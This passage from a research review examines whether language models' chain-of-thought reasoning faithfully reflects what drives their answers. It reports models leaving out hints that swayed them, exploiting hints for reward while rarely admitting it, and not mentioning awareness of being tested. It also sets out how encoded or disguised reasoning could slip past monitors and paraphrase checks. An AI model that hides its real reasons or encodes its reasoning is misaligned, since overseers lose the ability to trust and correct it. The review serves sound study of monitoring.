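- an answer in the question's metadata
- leaked code from the program that grades the answer
- a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%.

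Later results vary widely. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model that had not been trained to reason. Young tested 12 open-weight models with the six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

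Some of this variation comes from the method of measurement. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In 2026, Redwood Research repeated the hint test on 30 models in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* and couldn't reproduce the original figures for DeepSeek-R1. R1 seemed far more open about hints than Anthropic had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but the result was close to the published one when the older Claude 3 Opus was used. There is no independent way to tell which judge is right, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it.

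The comparison between correct and incorrect hints is more robust. All 30 models acknowledged a hint more often when it was wrong, with a median difference of 34 points. One reason could be that a model given a correct hint sometimes solves the problem itself, so the hint didn't cause its answer. Redwood therefore dropped every question that a model got right at least once in repeated attempts without the hint. The median difference fell to 19 points, but every model still acknowledged wrong hints more often. A correct hint probably lets the model find a sound argument for the answer, which leaves less reason to mention where the answer came from. The correct-hint results are based on small samples, with as few as 11 questions for some models and datasets.

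Anthropic had stated in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, that recent Claude models hardly use such hints any more. Redwood found that they still do, though less than older models. This matters because the test is uninformative when the hint doesn't change the answer.

A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer is incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this omission doesn't show the reasoning is unfaithful, because any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. They tested three small models and found that the reasoning didn't mention the hint for at least 80% of the hint-influenced answers. But the answers often depended on that reasoning, since replacing it with dots changed the answer in up to 60% of cases in one setting. They also found that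 part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions it.

They then sampled many chains of thought for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90% for one model. A monitor that reads only one sample could still miss the hint most of the time, since a 13% chance of a mention in each sample would be enough to produce that result (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). For hints in metadata or black squares, extra samples made little difference.

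Hints are also an artificial test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looks for contradictions on ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked if one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a different argument each time. The paper found unfaithful reasoning without any hints, though less of it in models trained to reason.

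On the other hand, hints may make reasoning look less revealing than it is in the cases that matter most to a monitor. A hint can change the final answer without affecting any intermediate step. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites the MonitorBench benchmark, where reasoning revealed less about cues that mainly affected the final answer than about conditions that shaped the intermediate steps. If a harmful plan needs many steps, the model may have to write some of them down.

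### Rewording the text and changing the reader

Paraphrasing the reasoning should destroy codes that depend on phrasing, punctuation or layout. Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the first part of each chain of thought without seeing the question, and the original model then continued from there. They reworded only the first part because the last sentences usually state the answer. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all tasks, so the phrasing wasn't what made the reasoning useful.

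That model had not gone through the long reinforcement learning used for today's reasoning models. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, tested an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had. The experiment had three steps:

1. Collect 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematics problems.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them.
3. Train one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases, then compare their accuracy on new problems.

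The two copies scored almost the same. Training on empty reasoning, or on counting from 1 to 3,000 before answering, gave poor results, so the model needed the content of the text.

Paraphrasing may leave part of a code intact. Roger estimates that it would destroy at least a fifth of the link between wording and answer. The two copies differed by about 1.4 points of accuracy, so encoded reasoning could account for at most 1.4 / 0.2 = 7 points, while reasoning as a whole added more than 50. The bound is rough, but it makes it unlikely that most of the useful reasoning was hidden in the wording.

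Anthropic later ran this kind of test on Claude Mythos Preview. Accuracy was about 86.4% with either the original or the paraphrased text, according to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the system card.

The two copies could score the same even if the original model used a code. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography* points out that some codes survive paraphrasing, and that the base model may fail to learn a code from a limited number of examples. The copy trained on paraphrases could also learn a reworded version of the code, much as a retrained evaluator learns L2X's one-pixel code. A drop in accuracy would be ambiguous too, because Sheffield and colleagues cite evidence that rewording can hurt performance just by removing words such as "maybe", which seem to help the model keep track of its uncertainty.

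As with activation descriptions, paraphrasing misses codes in the claims themselves. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that a model would happen to learn a sophisticated code, but Dingeto's results show that a simple one can arise, at least in small models with a co-trained reader.

Giving the reasoning to another model tests for private conventions more directly, as it did for activation descriptions. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography* measures how much the text improves the accuracy of the model that wrote it and of another reader, compared with having only the question. In simplified form, the score is

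gap = (writer's gain − other reader's gain) / writer's gain

To check this measure, the researchers used models that tracked a coin through a series of flips and wrote the results in code words. One model's own gain was 0.52. A reader that could decode some of its code words gained 0.37, so the gap was (0.52 − 0.37) / 0.52 ≈ 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for a reader that could decode none of them and about 0 when the model read its own text.

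The choice of reader affects the score. A weaker model can gain more from a text than the writer does because it starts with less knowledge, which makes the gap negative. A reader from the writer's family may decode conventions that an outsider misses, as copies of GPT-4o did with each other's invented languages. In one experiment, readers based on GPT-4.1 decoded more of another GPT-4.1 model's enciphered reasoning than readers based on the newer GPT-5 did.

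The result also depends on what the auditor wants to know. When the researchers scrambled the words in some reasoning but left the numbers intact, another model could still use it to predict answers to mathematics problems, but had much more trouble detecting remarks about being tested. The paraphrase results for Claude come from mathematics, so they are weak evidence about other things a model might write.

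### What each kind of training rewards

Training can push a model towards unused, incomplete or encoded reasoning, depending on what it rewards. Let x be the question, z the reasoning, y the model's answer and a the correct answer. Four common or proposed rewards are:

- answer only: 1 if y matches a, otherwise 0
- answer likelihood: p(a | x, z) or its logarithm
- reasoning text: a score for z itself, usually added to a reward for the answer
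- hidden question: log p(a | z), minus a baseline

An answer-only reward is the same for every text that leads to the correct answer, so it gives a model no reason to hide an influence or to mention it. Young reports that in Anthropic's hint experiments, training with this reward made models acknowledge hints more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

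Answer-likelihood rewards help when a program can't easily check answers, as in many subjects outside mathematics and coding. *GeneralThinker* (2026) removes the model's own answer from a response, puts the correct one in its place, and computes

reward = log p(a | x, z)

under the current model. *RLPR* (2025) also uses the probability of the correct answer as the reward.

This is close to the objective of a jointly trained explainer and reader, except that the reader also has the question. But it isn't as different from an answer-only reward as it looks. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) separates the sampling of the reasoning from the sampling of the answer. For a fixed z, if only one answer string counts as correct, then

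average over sampled answers of [1 if y = a] = p(a | x, z)

Both rewards therefore favour the same texts on average. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that the likelihood version is never noisier and is usually less noisy.

Less noise in the reward makes small effects of wording easier to reinforce. Suppose changing a bullet point to a number raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.55. With sampled answers, it would take about 200 attempts with each version for the difference to equal its standard error. With a likelihood reward, the difference shows up in a single comparison. Small improvements in real reasoning show up just as efficiently, so the reward doesn't favour codes in particular, but it makes a chance link between wording and answer easier to strengthen. The reader that computes the reward also changes along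 with the writer. Using a frozen model from another family to compute the likelihood would weaken this feedback between them.

Rewarding the reasoning text itself can make it more informative, as simulator-based training did for hints, or easier to check, as in prover–verifier games. It can also teach a model to write what the scorer rewards. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) found that penalising certain content can lead a model to express it in a disguised form that still drives its answers. Sheffield and colleagues think that light pressure to write clear English might keep reasoning readable, but they weakly favour applying none, because it could make the text less faithful or make a loss of faithfulness harder to notice.

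### Hiding the question from the answering step

A model can't bypass its reasoning if the reasoning is all it has. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, have a model write a short text about a question, then remove the question and have the model answer from the text alone. The reward is

log p(a | z) − log p′(a | z′)

where z′ and p′ come from a frozen copy of the original model. A penalty for drifting from that copy discourages unusual wording. The name comes from Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

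They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in this way and compared it with a version that could still use the question when answering:

| Questions | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
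| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but by 13 on the exam questions. The starting scores are suspiciously low, since guessing would give 25% on MMLU. Part of the improvement therefore probably came from learning to write texts that work without the question.

The reasoning also changed in a way that people can check. Before training, the model listed the numbers in an addition problem and then gave a wrong total. Afterwards, it added them one at a time.

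When Viteri and colleagues corrupted the reasoning, the model that couldn't see the question usually lost more accuracy than the version that could. On the science questions, it lost 25 points more, averaged over several kinds and degrees of damage. On the addition problems, it lost slightly less than the other version. Larger losses are partly to be expected, because the version that sees the question can fall back on it. The losses confirm that the model uses the text, but they don't show whether the text gives evidence for the answer or encodes it.

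This set-up should make a code more useful, since everything has to pass through the text. The writer has the question, so it could work out the answer and encode it. Viteri and colleagues argue that the drift penalty discourages such encoding, and that on hard problems the model can't work out the answer without writing the steps. The second argument doesn't apply to easier questions, which the model can answer without writing the steps.

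They therefore gave the texts to other models. As training went on, Llama's reasoning on GSM8K also became more useful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 and even GPT-2, a much older and weaker model that probably couldn't decode anything sophisticated. This is good evidence against a private code but weaker evidence of good reasoning, because a text that states the answer would also help every reader. Removing the final answer from each text before giving it to the other models would make the test stronger.

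A text can also give a misleading reason for a decision while still letting any reader predict that decision. In an experiment in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography*, a model summarised loan applications and then decided from the summary alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh ones always accepted, and the model learned to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones. An untrained copy predicted the decisions from these summaries as accurately as the trained model did, at 88%, so the summaries contained no private code. The decision did depend on the summary, but someone who read it would think that the applicant's finances had decided the case. Viteri and colleagues likewise claim only that their texts are sufficient for the answer, not that they reflect everything the model computed.

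### How readable reasoning is in 2026, and what could change it

Most evidence so far suggests that the reasoning text of language models is readable and useful. The models need it for hard problems, and rewording it barely affects their accuracy in mathematics. Disguised reasoning also seems hard to learn. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) found that models learned to hide a known message in a text much more easily than they learned to carry out a whole computation in text that looks innocent.

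Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. A monitor that reads thousands of transcripts can find a recurring problem even if it appears in the model's reasoning only some of the time.

But the text is becoming harder to follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and difficult language. The Claude Fable 5 card also reports that the model doesn't always mention its awareness of being tested or graded. Dense text makes a code harder to notice, but it isn't necessarily a code itself, since an expert's notes can be just as hard for an outsider to read.

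A larger change would be for models to stop reasoning in text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for useful monitoring, including that the text exists and is necessary for complex reasoning. Some experimental designs pass lists of numbers, instead of words, from one reasoning step to the next. Training can adjust those numbers directly, in whatever direction helps the next step. When the model reasons in words, reinforcement learning can only choose among texts that the model already has some chance of writing, which keeps the reasoning closer to human language.

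Sheffield and colleagues propose tracking this risk by measuring *opaque serial depth*, roughly the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through readable text. Text counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material and developers haven't since repurposed it to carry another kind of data. So a natural language autoencoder's descriptions don't count once training has strongly optimised them to encode activations.

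In open-weight models, this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 on a similar measure. A model that passed its internal state along at every step could be far deeper, because its depth would grow in proportion to the length of its reasoning. Developers can calculate this depth before training, but it doesn't show whether ordinary reinforcement learning has made the text misleading.

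*Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to monitor and investigate. Outside researchers already have limited access to models' reasoning. Redwood could obtain only summaries for the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models in its hint tests. In those summaries, the newest GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the hints they followed, but they may have done so in the original reasoning. Summaries also replace the original wording, so outside researchers can't use them to check whether it contained a code.
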